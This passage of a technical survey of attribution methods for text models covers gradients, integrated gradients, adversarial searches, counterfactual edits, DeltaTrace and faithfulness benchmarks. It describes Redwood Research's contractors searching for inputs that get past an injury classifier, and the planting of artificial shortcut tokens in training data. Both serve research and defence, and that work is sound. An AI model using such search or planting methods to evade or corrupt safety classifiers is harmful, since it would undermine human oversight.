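Greedy-AS leads in every column, but the first two columns contain the quantities it optimises, so Hsieh and colleagues concede that its success there "might not be surprising". The deletion result is more informative but not fully independent, because the test also changes embeddings, and its random replacements put methods that assume a zero baseline at a disadvantage.

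The plain gradient comes second in each of the first two columns, ahead of methods that need much more computation. Hsieh and colleagues suggest that it benefits from having no baseline. A simpler possible reason is that the gradient norm and the smallest shift agree in the calculation for the linear classifier and may nearly agree in a trained network.

In the deletion test on ImageNet photographs, SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, did better than Greedy-AS. Because SHAP's maps look noisy, Hsieh and colleagues suspect that it did so by finding brittle features, which change a model's answer easily but mean nothing to a person. But Greedy-AS is itself designed to look for features that are easy to disturb. Hsieh and colleagues defend its choices as meaningful by pointing to how the pictures look, which is an appeal to plausibility. They make the same appeal in their text example, where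 the five words chosen for a "sport" prediction all relate to sport.

The search can also be limited to one rival class, to find the smallest shift that changes the prediction to that class instead of to any other. For a handwritten 7, the map against 9 highlighted the dark area at the upper left, where extra ink would close the loop, and the map against 2 highlighted the lower right. This resembles the contrast between a target and a foil, but the map can also highlight an absence. This is harder in text. The missing "not" in "the film was good" has no embedding to shift, so the method can only highlight the words around where it would go.

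### Taking several steps instead of one

*On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP* (Yin, Shi and colleagues, 2021) introduces a method that uses the same kind of search with less computation. It starts at the text's embeddings and takes several small steps that lower the predicted class's score, recomputing the gradient each time and staying within a fixed distance of the start. A word's score is how far its embedding has moved. A second version scores each word by the negative dot product of its original embedding and the movement. After a single step, these two scores rank words exactly as the gradient norm and gradient times input do, respectively.

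The extra steps matter when the slope changes along the way. The toy classifier's slope is constant, so the search moves "superb", "dull" and "film" by the same amount however many steps it takes.

Yin and colleagues compared the methods by explaining BERT and a recurrent classifier on 200 test texts from each of three datasets: film reviews (SST-2), Yelp reviews, and news articles about either world affairs or business. One test deleted the highest-scoring words and measured the drop in the prediction. Another, called sensitivity, measured the smallest shift in those words that changed the predicted class. The table shows two of the six combinations of model and dataset.

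| Method | BERT, SST-2: drop after deletion (higher is better) | BERT, SST-2: smallest shift (lower is better) | Recurrent, Yelp: drop after deletion (higher is better) | Recurrent, Yelp: smallest shift (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.202 | 0.853 | 0.035 | 14.24 |
| Gradient norm | 0.371 | 0.546 | 0.139 | 9.44 |
| Distance moved in several steps | 0.373 | 0.542 | 0.166 | 8.94 |
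| Gradient times input | 0.257 | 0.814 | 0.610 | 11.72 |
| Several steps times input | 0.390 | 0.560 | 0.663 | 11.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.420 | 0.711 | 0.780 | 12.39 |
| LIME | 0.562 | 0.626 | 0.378 | 12.50 |

Scoring words by the distance moved gave the best results on the smallest-shift test in all six combinations. But its lead over the plain gradient norm was only about 0.7% to 7%, and the test finds its shift with the same procedure that produces the scores. On a test that deleted words, the method did much worse than LIME on BERT and trailed integrated gradients by even more on the recurrent model.

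Deletion tests have the opposite bias. They favor LIME and single-word removal, which also work by taking words out. Yin and colleagues recommend choosing a method according to the kind of faithfulness a user needs. That is sensible, but it also means that a method's success on a test that matches how it works is weak evidence that it is better overall.

The version multiplied by the input has better evidence, because it improved results on a test that doesn't resemble the method. On BERT's news predictions, deleting the words ranked highest by gradient times input lowered the prediction by 0.081, compared with 0.039 for random words. Taking several steps increased the drop to 0.205, still well below LIME's 0.461. Yin and colleagues attribute the multi-step improvement to saturation, since a few steps can move the embedding out of a region where the gradient is zero.

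One of their examples explains much of the disagreement between the tests. BERT classified a sentence containing "hate" as positive. Deleting "hate" hardly affects the prediction, because the word was evidence against the positive class, but making it more hostile could turn the prediction negative. The adversarial score therefore ranks "hate" highly, which is a mistake by the standard of a deletion test. Choosing words by how much they can change the prediction thus mixes evidence for a class with evidence against it, as an unsigned gradient does.

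Small shifts have one clear advantage when deleting a word would break the sentence. In "I saw a cat with a telescope", a parser has to decide whether "with" belongs to "saw" or to "cat". Yin and colleagues explained such decisions in 100 sentences. The parse after a deletion had a similarity of about 0.8 to the original parse, compared with about 0.95 after a shift. A shift therefore tests the attachment of "with" while leaving most of the sentence's structure in place. Even on this task, following the gradient for several steps was barely better than using the gradient norm, with a smallest shift of 3.358 against 3.373.

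### An adversarial example as the baseline

Integrated gradients require someone to choose a baseline. In a paper on image models, cited in the survey *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Pan, Li and Zhu (2021) proposed finding the baseline through an adversarial search. Their method, adversarial gradient integration, adds up gradients along a path between the input and a nearby altered version that the model assigns to another class. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024), which also concerns images, argues that this removes the ambiguity in choosing a baseline because the model determines it.

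Using the nearest tie between the classes as the baseline removes the need to choose a black image or a zero vector, but readers may not get the answer they want from the scores. In the toy classifier, the smallest change that makes the two logits equal shifts each of the three embeddings by about (0.07, −0.13). Adding up the gradients along the path back to the original input gives "superb", "dull" and "film" a score of −0.33 each. The scores add up correctly to −1, the difference between the logits, but "superb" now looks like evidence for a negative verdict. The baseline still contains a slightly altered "superb", so the comparison can't show what the word's presence contributed.

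Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher who has criticised much attribution research, objects to how Pan and colleagues judged their results. They called their maps "obviously better" than the alternatives, which he treats as an example of researchers declaring success after looking at pictures.

### Edits made of real words

A shifted embedding usually matches no word, so nobody can read the altered text. CLOSS, the method Pope and Fern (2021) introduce in *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search*, uses the shift only to get suggestions and then builds a readable text from them. The result is a counterfactual, a version of the input with a few different words and a different label.

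CLOSS first optimises the embeddings towards the other class, with a penalty that keeps most of them unchanged. A language-model head, retrained to work with the classifier's own encoder, turns the shifted representations into 30 possible replacements for each position. CLOSS then estimates how useful each replacement is in combination with others, and searches for a small set that changes the label. To save time, it considers only the positions with high squared-product scores, Pope's variant of NormGrad.

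The estimate in the middle is a Shapley value restricted to sets of a fixed size. It is the average effect of the sets that contain a replacement minus the average effect of those that don't. In the earlier example of the saturated unit, suppose there are three possible replacements. Two remove the signals from "dull" and "tedious" respectively, and the third changes "film". Among sets of two, only the pair that changes both "dull" and "tedious" has an effect, which we can call 1. The replacement for "dull" is in two sets with an average effect of 0.5, and the set without it has an effect of 0, so its value is 0.5. The replacement for "tedious" also gets 0.5 and the one for "film" gets −1, whereas a gradient would have given all three a score of zero.

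Pope and Fern tested CLOSS on 1,000 film reviews of at most 100 words, and on QNLI, a dataset for classifying whether a passage answers a question. They allowed changes to at most 15% of the tokens and compared CLOSS with HotFlip, which they had adapted and tuned for this task. The figures below are for RoBERTa on the film reviews. Perplexity measures how unlikely the edited text is under GPT-2, so lower is better.

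| Method | Label unchanged | Tokens changed | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLOSS | 4.2% | 3.1% | 72 |
| CLOSS without Shapley values | 9.4% | 5.7% | 85 |
| CLOSS without optimised embeddings | 7.3% | 3.3% | 63 |
| HotFlip, tuned | 7.1% | 5.1% | 122 |

The second row is the most useful for judging gradient scores. Without Shapley values, CLOSS ranks replacements by the squared-product score of the word each would replace, and it fails more than twice as often and changes nearly twice as many tokens. Such a score can show where the model is sensitive, but not which replacements would matter or which work together. On QNLI, tuned HotFlip failed slightly less often than CLOSS (3.4% against 5.1%) but changed more of the text.

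CLOSS often flipped a review's predicted label by changing one or two sentiment words, even though the rest of the review still supported the old label. Pope and Fern suggest from this that the model responds to a few trigger words and ignores most of the text. On QNLI, CLOSS could often turn a "yes" into a "no" by changing a few words that the question and the passage shared, which suggests that the classifier relied more on overlapping words than on whether the passage answered the question.

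A successful edit proves that changing those words changes the label, but not that the other words were unimportant. In the toy text, replacing "dull" with "film" makes the label positive, and so does replacing "film" with "superb". Each edit changes a different word, and CLOSS stops at the first successful edit it finds. When a classifier's decision is close, several such edits usually exist, so a developer should look at more than one before concluding that the classifier depends on a particular word.

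### What remains when the low-scoring words go

A related method searches for words that are enough to keep a prediction, rather than words that would change it. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed the word with the lowest importance score and stopped just before the prediction changed. They scored words by gradient times input, which in their experiments chose the same words as testing the removal of each one. If these scores measure importance, the remaining words should be the ones that justify the prediction.

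The shortened inputs were mostly nonsense. Given a paragraph about Nikola Tesla, a question-answering model correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. Feng and colleagues reduced the question to "did", and the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91. They repeated this on SNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and on questions about pictures. When they searched for the shortest version that kept the model's answer, an average of 2.3 words remained for the paragraph questions, 1.5 for SNLI and 2.3 for the picture questions.

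The model's accuracy stays the same because the procedure never lets the prediction change, but people did much worse. Feng and colleagues gave crowd workers 200 examples per task that the model had got right, and also asked them to choose between each reduced text and one of the same length made by removing words at random.

| Task | People's accuracy, full text | People's accuracy, reduced text | Preferred reduced over random |
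|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a paragraph | 80.6% | 31.7% | 53.7% |
| SNLI, follows | 76.4% | 27.7% | 42.3% |
| SNLI, neither | 55.4% | 52.7% | 50.6% |
| SNLI, contradicts | 76.2% | 60.6% | 49.9% |
| Questions about a picture | 76.1% | 40.6% | 61.6% |

(The paragraph task measures accuracy as an F1 score.)

Feng and colleagues attribute this to the models being overconfident on inputs unlike their training data. The importance scores are also unstable. In one question about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after a single unimportant word was removed. A word with a low score in the full text may therefore become important once other words are removed.

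The procedure shortened only the question, which is another reason not to treat "did" as the explanation for the original answer. With the paragraph intact, the model could still have picked out a likely answer from it alone. "Did" is enough to keep the prediction on this unusual input, but different words may have influenced the prediction when the model was given the whole question.

The same risk applies to any adversarial objective. The harder a search optimises over inputs, the more likely it is to find places where the model behaves oddly, so the words it returns may be brittle. The result can still be correct, and learning that "did" is sufficient is useful to a developer looking for weaknesses, but a customer who wants to know why a system rejected an application learns very little from it.

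Feng and colleagues reduced the problem by fine-tuning the models to be unsure about the shortened inputs. The inputs left after shortening grew to 5.0, 2.2 and 2.9 words, and accuracy on ordinary examples barely changed. Adversarial training, which removed most of the feature leakage in image models, may also help, since *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) shows that one form of it tends to shrink the weights on weak features. With either method, though, the explanation describes the retrained model rather than the original.

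### Highlights and word swaps at Redwood Research

The AI safety organisation Redwood Research put word highlights to practical use. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues trained a classifier to reject story continuations in which somebody gets hurt. They hired contractors to find injuries it missed, so they could retrain it on those failures.

The contractors used an interface that showed the current injury score and had two aids. Yellow highlights marked the words with the largest gradient norms, where a small shift in the embedding would change the score most. A substitution tool let the contractor click on a word and see plausible replacements from a language model, sorted by how much each lowered the score. A brightly highlighted word might have no useful replacement, because replacing a word isn't a small shift in its embedding. The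 highlight also had no sign, so it didn't show which direction of shift would lower the score.

Failures became harder to find as the classifier improved. Partway through the project, Ziegler and colleagues retrained it on the examples they had collected, and the average time per new example rose from 13 to 22 minutes. In the final evaluation, contractors took about twice as long to defeat the last classifier as the first.

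How much the interface helped is less certain. In an informal test, one contractor found a failure about every 20 minutes with the substitution tool and only one in three and a half hours without it, roughly a tenfold difference. But that was one person, who found the work much more frustrating without the tool. Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, a later and more sober account, puts the speed-up from the tools at a factor of two. Redwood guesses that the tools would help more with more blatant failures, one of which took about 40 minutes to find with the tools even after all the retraining.

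According to the same account, the team never analysed the effect of individual tools such as the highlighting, and much of the measured improvement probably came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the contractors' examples. If so, search time doubled partly because the classifier had been trained against that kind of search, just as an attribution method does best on a test that uses its own perturbations.

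In 2023, Casper called the project successful and impressive, and the only case he knew of in which attribution had taught people something truly new about a model. His reservations were that it took a lot of human effort and explored only examples close to existing ones, but he thought an automated version could help diagnose models.

However, he attributes the success to the highlights, which Redwood's evidence doesn't support. The informal test points to the substitution tool as the source of the benefit, and the twofold speedup was measured for the whole interface. The contractors might have worked just as fast with a list of replacements and no highlights.

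## Averaging gradients and changing the backward pass

Integrated gradients average the slopes along a straight line from a baseline to the text, and give each word a share of the total change in the output between the two ends. The user fixes this path in advance, whereas an adversarial search moves the text's embeddings in whatever direction changes the decision fastest. Several newer methods aim for a similar division with one altered backward pass, which makes them practical for large language models and long prompts. Researchers often consider it a strength that a method's shares add up to the right total, but many different sets of shares have the same total.

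### Slopes along a line

Write x for the text's embeddings, b for the baseline and F for the output. The score for embedding number i is:

(xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the text. A token's score is the sum of the attributions for the numbers in its embedding. In practice, software averages the gradient at evenly spaced points on the line, with one backward pass per point. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which introduced the method, found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, although a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. The paper advises developers to check the total and add points if it isn't close enough.

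The scores sum to F(x) − F(b) because of the chain rule. As α grows, F changes at the rate Σᵢ (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ. Integrating this rate from α = 0 to 1 gives the total change, and integrating each term separately gives the individual scores. This property is called completeness. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of a score, since a score of 0.2 then stands for 0.2 units of output.

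In the toy classifier, zero embeddings give both logits a value of 0 and the positive class a probability of 0.5. The probability for "superb dull film" is 0.27, so the scores should add up to the difference, −0.23. Integrated gradients give "superb" 0.69, "dull" −0.69 and "film" −0.23, which add up to −0.23. The gradient-times-input scores for the same probability were 0.59, −0.59 and −0.20, which add up to −0.20. A logit's gradient is the same everywhere in this classifier, so the two methods give the same scores for it.

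The improvement is larger for the saturated unit min(1, a + b), where "dull" and "tedious" each supply 1 and both slopes at the text are zero. On the line from zero, the two signals sum to 1 at the halfway point. Both slopes are 1 before that point and 0 after it, so each word scores 0.5 and the total matches the unit's output of 1. If "dull" supplied 3 and "tedious" 1, the unit would saturate a quarter of the way along the line and the scores would be 0.75 and 0.25, although either word alone would still be enough to bring the output to 1.

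Averaging therefore fixes saturation, but not the other kinds of mixing. The gradient at each point still sums the contributions from every route between a word and the output, and it still depends on which output the user chose. If a word's slope is positive on the first half of the line and negative on the second, the two halves can cancel and leave the word with a score near zero.

Completeness also does not determine how words that work together should share the credit. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives an example in which the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is zero, and the inputs are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assign the whole change to the first input, because it is the smaller one at every point on the line from the baseline. Shapley values give each input half. Both divisions add up to 1, and removing either input would lower the output to 0. The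 paper calls a preference between them "somewhat subjective".

The paper proves that, among methods that integrate gradients along a path, only the one that uses a straight line always gives interchangeable inputs equal scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of the mathematics, points out that this proof and later ones fix the type of method and the path in advance, so integrated gradients still rest on assumptions. The proofs also hold for any baseline, so they give no basis for choosing one.

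### What to put in place of a word

For text, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends the zero vector as the baseline. It argues that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so a vector of length zero represents the least important input. The paper used this baseline on a convolutional network that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. The maps highlighted sensible phrases such as "how many", but also showed the name "charles" as evidence for a yes-or-no question. Developers want to find accidental associations like this, though the paper doesn't report changing the name to confirm it.

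The paper acknowledges that the zero vector isn't a valid input to a text network. No token has that embedding, so the model's output there may be a poor guide to its output for a text without the word.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe a model for which the choice is less arbitrary. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns by restoring hidden tokens. During training, a mask token replaces each token with a probability between 0 and 1 that varies from text to text, so the model is trained on texts ranging from unmasked to fully masked. Madsen and colleagues argue that it learns a representation of "no information at this position", and that replacing a word with the mask token produces a familiar kind of input.

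Autoregressive models, which include most current language models, learn to predict each token from the real tokens before it, so they don't learn what a blank position means. A user has to represent one with a zero vector, an average embedding, a padding token or an end-of-text token. BERT has a mask token, but its pretraining hid only about 15% of the tokens at a time, so a fully masked review is still unlike the text it was trained on.

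A trained mask only partly solves the problem for integrated gradients. The points between the baseline and the text blend mask and word embeddings in ways that never occurred in training. A mask also indicates that some unknown word is present. If a mask replaces "dull", the model may process the text as if a typical adjective came before "film". The score for "dull" would then be relative to a typical adjective rather than to a text with no word there.

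### Why gradient times input doesn't add up in a transformer

Averaging over many points takes a lot of compute for a large model, so it would help to get scores with the right total from one backward pass. Gradient times input does this for some networks. Suppose that multiplying every input by t multiplies the output by t. Differentiating both sides with respect to t, at t = 1, shows that the scores add up to the output. Linear layers without biases and the ReLU function meet this condition, but at least two operations in transformers don't.

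One is attention. Write a head's output at one position as y = Σⱼ Aⱼvⱼ, with attention weights Aⱼ, values vⱼ and query-key similarities sⱼ. Multiplying all the token vectors by t multiplies each value vⱼ by t, but it multiplies each similarity by t², because a similarity is the product of a query and a key. The attention weights therefore change as well. If the layers have no biases, the gradient-times-input scores add up to:

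y + 2 Σⱼ Aⱼ(sⱼ − s̄)vⱼ

where s̄ is the average similarity, weighted by attention. The second term is an error caused by the changing weights.

Suppose a head gives "superb" a similarity of 1.10 and a value of 2, and gives "film" a similarity of 0 and a value of 0. The weights are then 0.75 and 0.25, and the output is 1.5, but the scores add up to 2.32. Swapping the two values changes the output to 0.5 and the sum of the scores to −0.32, which has the wrong sign.

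The other operation is layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's numbers from each number and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling the vector doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the output doesn't change, and gradient times input sums to zero whatever the output is. Implementations add a small constant ε to the variance v, which makes the sum equal to the output multiplied by ε/(v + ε). With v = 1 and ε = 0.00001, the sum is about a hundred-thousandth of the output.

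Many newer models skip the subtraction and divide by the root mean square, which has the same effect. For the vector (3, 4), the root mean square is 3.54 and the first output number is 3/3.54 = 0.85. Gradient times input gives the 3 a score of 0.54 and the 4 a score of −0.54.

BERT adds each token's word, position and segment embeddings and normalises the sum before the first block, so gradient times input on that sum is almost zero for every token. Maps based on the word embedding alone avoid this only because they leave out the position and segment embeddings, whose scores cancel the word's. This may be one reason gradient times input did poorly on BERT in the deletion tests by Yin, Shi and colleagues.

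Many recent models also multiply two signals inside their feed-forward layers. Gradient times input assigns the full product to each signal, so the attributions sum to twice the output.

### Constants and half shares

*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) restores the total by treating the attention weights and the normalisation denominator as constants during the backward pass. The forward pass, and so the prediction, stays the same. In the example head, "superb" then scores 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 and "film" scores 0, which adds up to the output. In the normalisation example, the input 3 gets a score of 0.85 and the input 4 gets 0.

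*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method, RelP, which also covers the feed-forward layers. When the network multiplies two signals, RelP halves the gradient so that each signal receives half the product. It treats smooth activation functions as multiplication by a constant.

These rules remove the errors that come from rescaling, but they also discard the real influence a word can have by directing the model's attention to other words. *DELTATRACE* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a passage that names a playwright, William Shakespeare, and a composer, William Walton. The phrase "the author of the play" indicates which name to use. If the attention weights are treated as constants, the scores still add up, but the phrase gets no credit for directing attention to Shakespeare, and the name itself gets it all.

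AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, lets credit pass through the attention weights. It splits the credit for the product of weights and values equally between the two, does the same for the product of queries and keys, and keeps the ordinary derivative of the softmax. In the example head, the values and the attention weights each receive 0.75, but the softmax derivative reduces the weights' share to 0.21 before it reaches the similarities. The words that direct attention now get some credit, but the scores add up to 0.96 instead of 1.5.

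A saturated head passes back very little gradient through this route. GIM, another method that Arora and colleagues tested, halves the similarities before taking the derivative of the softmax. For a head that puts 0.99 of its attention on one token, this raises the slope of that weight with respect to its own similarity from about 0.01 to 0.04. The larger slope makes the influence visible, but it is the slope for a less focused head than the one in the model.

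### DeltaTrace: slopes between two runs

DeltaTrace, the method of Liang and colleagues, runs a language model on a prompt and adds up the log-probabilities of every token in a stored response. It then replaces all the prompt tokens to be explained with the end-of-sequence token and scores the same response again. The method divides the difference between the two totals among the replaced tokens as signed scores.

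DeltaTrace divides the difference using a secant slope instead of the slope at a single point. The secant slope is the change in an operation's output between the two runs divided by the change in its input. For the saturated unit, the input falls from 2 to 0 and the output from 1 to 0, so the secant slope is 0.5. "Dull" and "tedious" each score 0.5, as they do with integrated gradients, but without evaluating any points between the two runs.

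Both factors of a product may change between the two runs, so DeltaTrace multiplies each factor's change by the other factor's average over those runs. Suppose that masking changes the example head's weights from 0.75 and 0.25 to 0.5 each, and both values to 0. The value of "superb" changes by 2 and its average weight is 0.625, which gives 1.25. Its weight changes by 0.25 and its average value is 1, which gives 0.25. These add up to the full change of 1.5.

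The 0.25 then passes back through the softmax to the queries and keys. For each attention weight, the rule starts from the secant slope (A₁ − A₀)/(ln A₁ − ln A₀), where A₁ is the weight in the original run and A₀ is the weight in the masked run. It then subtracts a weighted average, because the weights in a row add up to one. The token scores add up exactly to the measured difference when similar rules are used for normalisation and for models that replace some attention layers with a recurrent memory.

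DeltaTrace therefore fixes saturation, keeps a word's influence on attention, and avoids the small gradients that a confident model produces. If masking lowers a response token's probability from 0.99 to 0.01, its log-probability falls by 4.6, however flat the curve was at 0.99. But the method still adds up every route from a word to the response. It also mixes signals in a new way, by summing over the whole response, so a word scores zero if it makes the reasoning more likely and the final answer less likely by the same amount.

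Its shares also depend on how the network arranges its calculations. Suppose the output is the product of three signals, each of which is 0 in the masked run and 1 in the original. If the network multiplies the first two signals and then the third, the shares are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. If it multiplies the last two first, they are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, even though the function, the inputs and the total are the same. Integrated gradients give each signal a third in both cases, because ordinary gradients depend only on the function. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* made this objection to older methods that chain secant slopes, including DeepLIFT.

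Liang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-8B with 1,243 examples from 13 tasks. In the retrieval tasks, the model finds values stored under certain keys in a long text. Other tasks involve following a variable through several assignments, combining facts from a passage (HotpotQA) or solving mathematics problems (MATH). The deletion columns give the area under the curve of the response score as text is deleted. The evidence columns show how often the marked evidence was within a fixed share of top-ranked tokens. FlashTrace is an earlier method that traces importance back through long responses.

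| Task | Deletion, lower is better (AttnLRP / FlashTrace / DeltaTrace) | Evidence found (AttnLRP / FlashTrace / DeltaTrace) |
|---|---|---|
| Two values of one key | 0.140 / 0.069 / 0.060 | 25.4% / 53.5% / 77.8% |
| Values of eight keys | 0.377 / 0.352 / 0.429 | 7.6% / 7.7% / 13.6% |
| Variable, two steps | 0.319 / 0.132 / 0.100 | 83.4% / 72.4% / 93.8% |
| HotpotQA | 0.155 / 0.033 / 0.028 | 87.5% / 75.0% / 85.4% |
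| MATH | 0.368 / 0.349 / 0.232 | not tested |

DeltaTrace had the best deletion score of seven methods on 10 of the 13 tasks. It lost to FlashTrace on all three tasks with several keys, although it found more of the marked evidence there. On Qwen3.5-9B, which combines attention with a recurrent memory, it beat FlashTrace, the only other method tested, on 9 of the 13 tasks in the deletion test.

The deletion test suits DeltaTrace because it masks words with the same end-of-sequence token that DeltaTrace uses as its reference. The evidence test is more independent. In the retrieval tasks, the researchers inserted the sentences containing the answers, so the marks don't depend on anyone's opinion of which words look important. Neither test included integrated gradients or gradient times input, so the results don't show how much the secant slopes improve on ordinary ones.

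The method needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, and its extra memory grows in proportion to the length of the text. On 16 examples, it took 11.4 seconds in total and used at most 18.8 GB of memory, compared with 12.2 seconds and 21.5 GB for the fastest setting of FlashTrace.

### Comparing the methods inside the model

Arora and colleagues compared several of these methods on a common benchmark, but they scored model components, mainly attention heads and feed-forward layers, not words. The scores also describe a whole task rather than a single text, so they can't be used to highlight words. The comparison is still useful here because the methods compute their gradients in the same way.

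The benchmark pairs each text with an altered version that has a different answer. After a method ranks the components, the test keeps the highest-ranked ones and gives the others their activations from the altered text. It then measures how much of the model's preference for the original answer remains. The main score, CPR, averages this over different numbers of kept components. A score of 1 means the preference is on average as strong as in the full model, and a random ranking scores about 0.25. Arora and colleagues added a second score, compactness, which measures how often the model still prefers the original answer and gives more weight to small sets of kept components.

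Arora and colleagues also proposed Matryoshka attribution, which learns to rank components through training. Every component starts with a score of zero. Each training step draws a random number k and turns the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k. The method moves the activations of low-weight components towards their values on the altered text and adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. They prove that the first step gives, on average, a form of integrated gradients. Later steps differ because they measure each component with the less important ones already partly switched off, which accounts for how components work together.

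The table shows validation averages over 12 combinations of model and task, with models ranging from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| RelP | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| RelP with ordinary attention gradients | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| RelP with a softmax rule that preserves the total | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 points | 0.82 | 0.29 |
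| Integrated gradients, 10 points | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| Older learned mask (DBM) | 1.48 | 0.31 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 |

Three versions of RelP show that preserving the total exactly doesn't guarantee better scores. Standard RelP preserves the total by ignoring the influence on attention weights. A second version lets ordinary gradients through the attention weights, which breaks the total but improves both averages. A third includes this influence and preserves the total, but has the lowest averages of the three. The order varies by task, and when Llama had to complete a sentence with the right name, standard RelP scored 1.11 and the version with ordinary gradients scored 0.41.

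Arora and colleagues cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues about attribution methods that are complete and whose scores for a sum of functions equal the sum of the scores for each function. Such methods can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model responds to changes near an input. The saturated unit is a mild example, because integrated gradients give "dull" a score of 0.5 even though changing the word slightly, or deleting it alone, has no effect.

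Matryoshka attribution has a large lead on CPR but little or no lead on compactness. For individual neurons in Llama's feed-forward layers, its CPR averaged 6.2 over eight tasks, compared with 1.5 for integrated gradients, but integrated gradients scored slightly higher on compactness, at 0.60 against 0.56. Integrated gradients also scored higher on compactness for connections between parts of the model, at about 0.94 against 0.83 for the standard version of Matryoshka attribution.

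Part of the learned ranking's lead on CPR comes from its training objective, which raises the same logit difference that CPR measures. A CPR of 2 means the kept components produce a logit difference in favor of the original answer about twice as large as the full model's. A ranking can achieve this by leaving out components that reduce the difference, so a high CPR may reward removing counter-evidence more than giving a faithful account of the computation. Compactness avoids this problem because it depends only on whether the original answer wins, and by that measure integrated gradients with ten points are almost as good as the learned ranking. With five points they are much worse, and increasing from ten to thirty improved neither score.

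## Testing whether highlights are faithful

CPR and compactness rank the same methods differently, and tests of word highlights disagree just as much. Nobody knows which words an ordinary classifier used, so there is no correct map to compare a highlight with. One solution is to train a classifier whose most important words are known in advance.

### Planting a rule in the data

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) added artificial tokens to some training texts and labeled those texts according to the tokens. A classifier trained on this data learns the rule as a shortcut, so a faithful map should rank the artificial tokens first.

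They used tokens such as #0 and #1, which occur nowhere in the original data. To make an example, they picked a real text, inserted the tokens at random positions and set the label by one of three rules, regardless of the text's content. These examples made each dataset 20% larger. In the simplest rule, #0 or #1 alone determines the label. In the second, #0 or #1 determines the label only if another special token is also present. In the third, both appear and the first one determines the label. For the two-token rules, they also put single tokens into ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that a lone token would not indicate the label.

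The test works only if the classifier uses the rule. Bastings and colleagues trained BERT and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on three datasets: single sentences from film reviews (SST-2), whole reviews (IMDB), and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. On test texts that all contained a shortcut, each of these models was right at least 99.7% of the time. Models trained on the original data scored 50% on the same texts, no better than guessing, so the other words couldn't have indicated the right answer.

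Each cell in the table lists precision for the single-token, context and order rules in turn. Precision is the share of the top-ranked tokens that belong to the shortcut, counting the top one token for the single-token rule and the top two for the others.

| Model and score | SST-2 | IMDB | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient norm | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.87 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 |
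| BERT, average slope | 0.41 / 0.44 / 0.42 | 0.41 / 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.41 / 0.45 / 0.44 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.50 | 0.41 / 0.43 / 0.47 |
| BERT, integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.71 / 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.99 / 0.62 / 0.61 | 0.69 / 0.50 / 0.47 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98 / 0.88 / 0.77 | 0.99 / 0.77 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 0.59 / 0.78 |
| LSTM, gradient norm | 0.95 / 0.50 / 0.51 | 1.00 / 0.50 / 0.52 | 0.37 / 0.54 / 0.56 |
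| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 / 0.76 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.35 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.68 / 0.88 |

The gradient norm, one of the simplest scores, was almost perfect on BERT, but on the LSTM it typically found only one of the two tokens. Under the context rule in the toxicity data, a reader would have to go through an average of 26 tokens in the LSTM's ranking to find both, compared with two in BERT's. Gradient times input worked fairly well on the LSTM and badly on BERT.

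Small choices in how the scores were computed changed precision a lot. Averaging a token's slopes, instead of taking the length of the gradient, lets positive and negative slopes cancel, and precision on BERT fell to about 0.4. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline had exactly the same precision on BERT as gradient times input in all nine cases, with either 100 or 1,000 points. Layer normalisation would explain this if the scores came from BERT's summed embeddings, because the gradient would then keep the same direction all along the line from the baseline to the input, and averaging couldn't change the ranking. Using a mask token as the baseline mostly helped, but using a padding token lowered precision to 0.14 in one case.

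All these figures come from a single training run. The planted rule also favors the gradient norm, because when a single token decides the label, its sensitivity and contribution should both be high. Precision doesn't measure whether a score gets a word's direction right. Real shortcuts are often weaker than the planted rule. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) planted shortcuts in Yelp reviews, and the average SHAP score of the planted words for the top rating fell from about 1.58 to 0.53 when the shortcut's strength dropped from 1 to 0.8.

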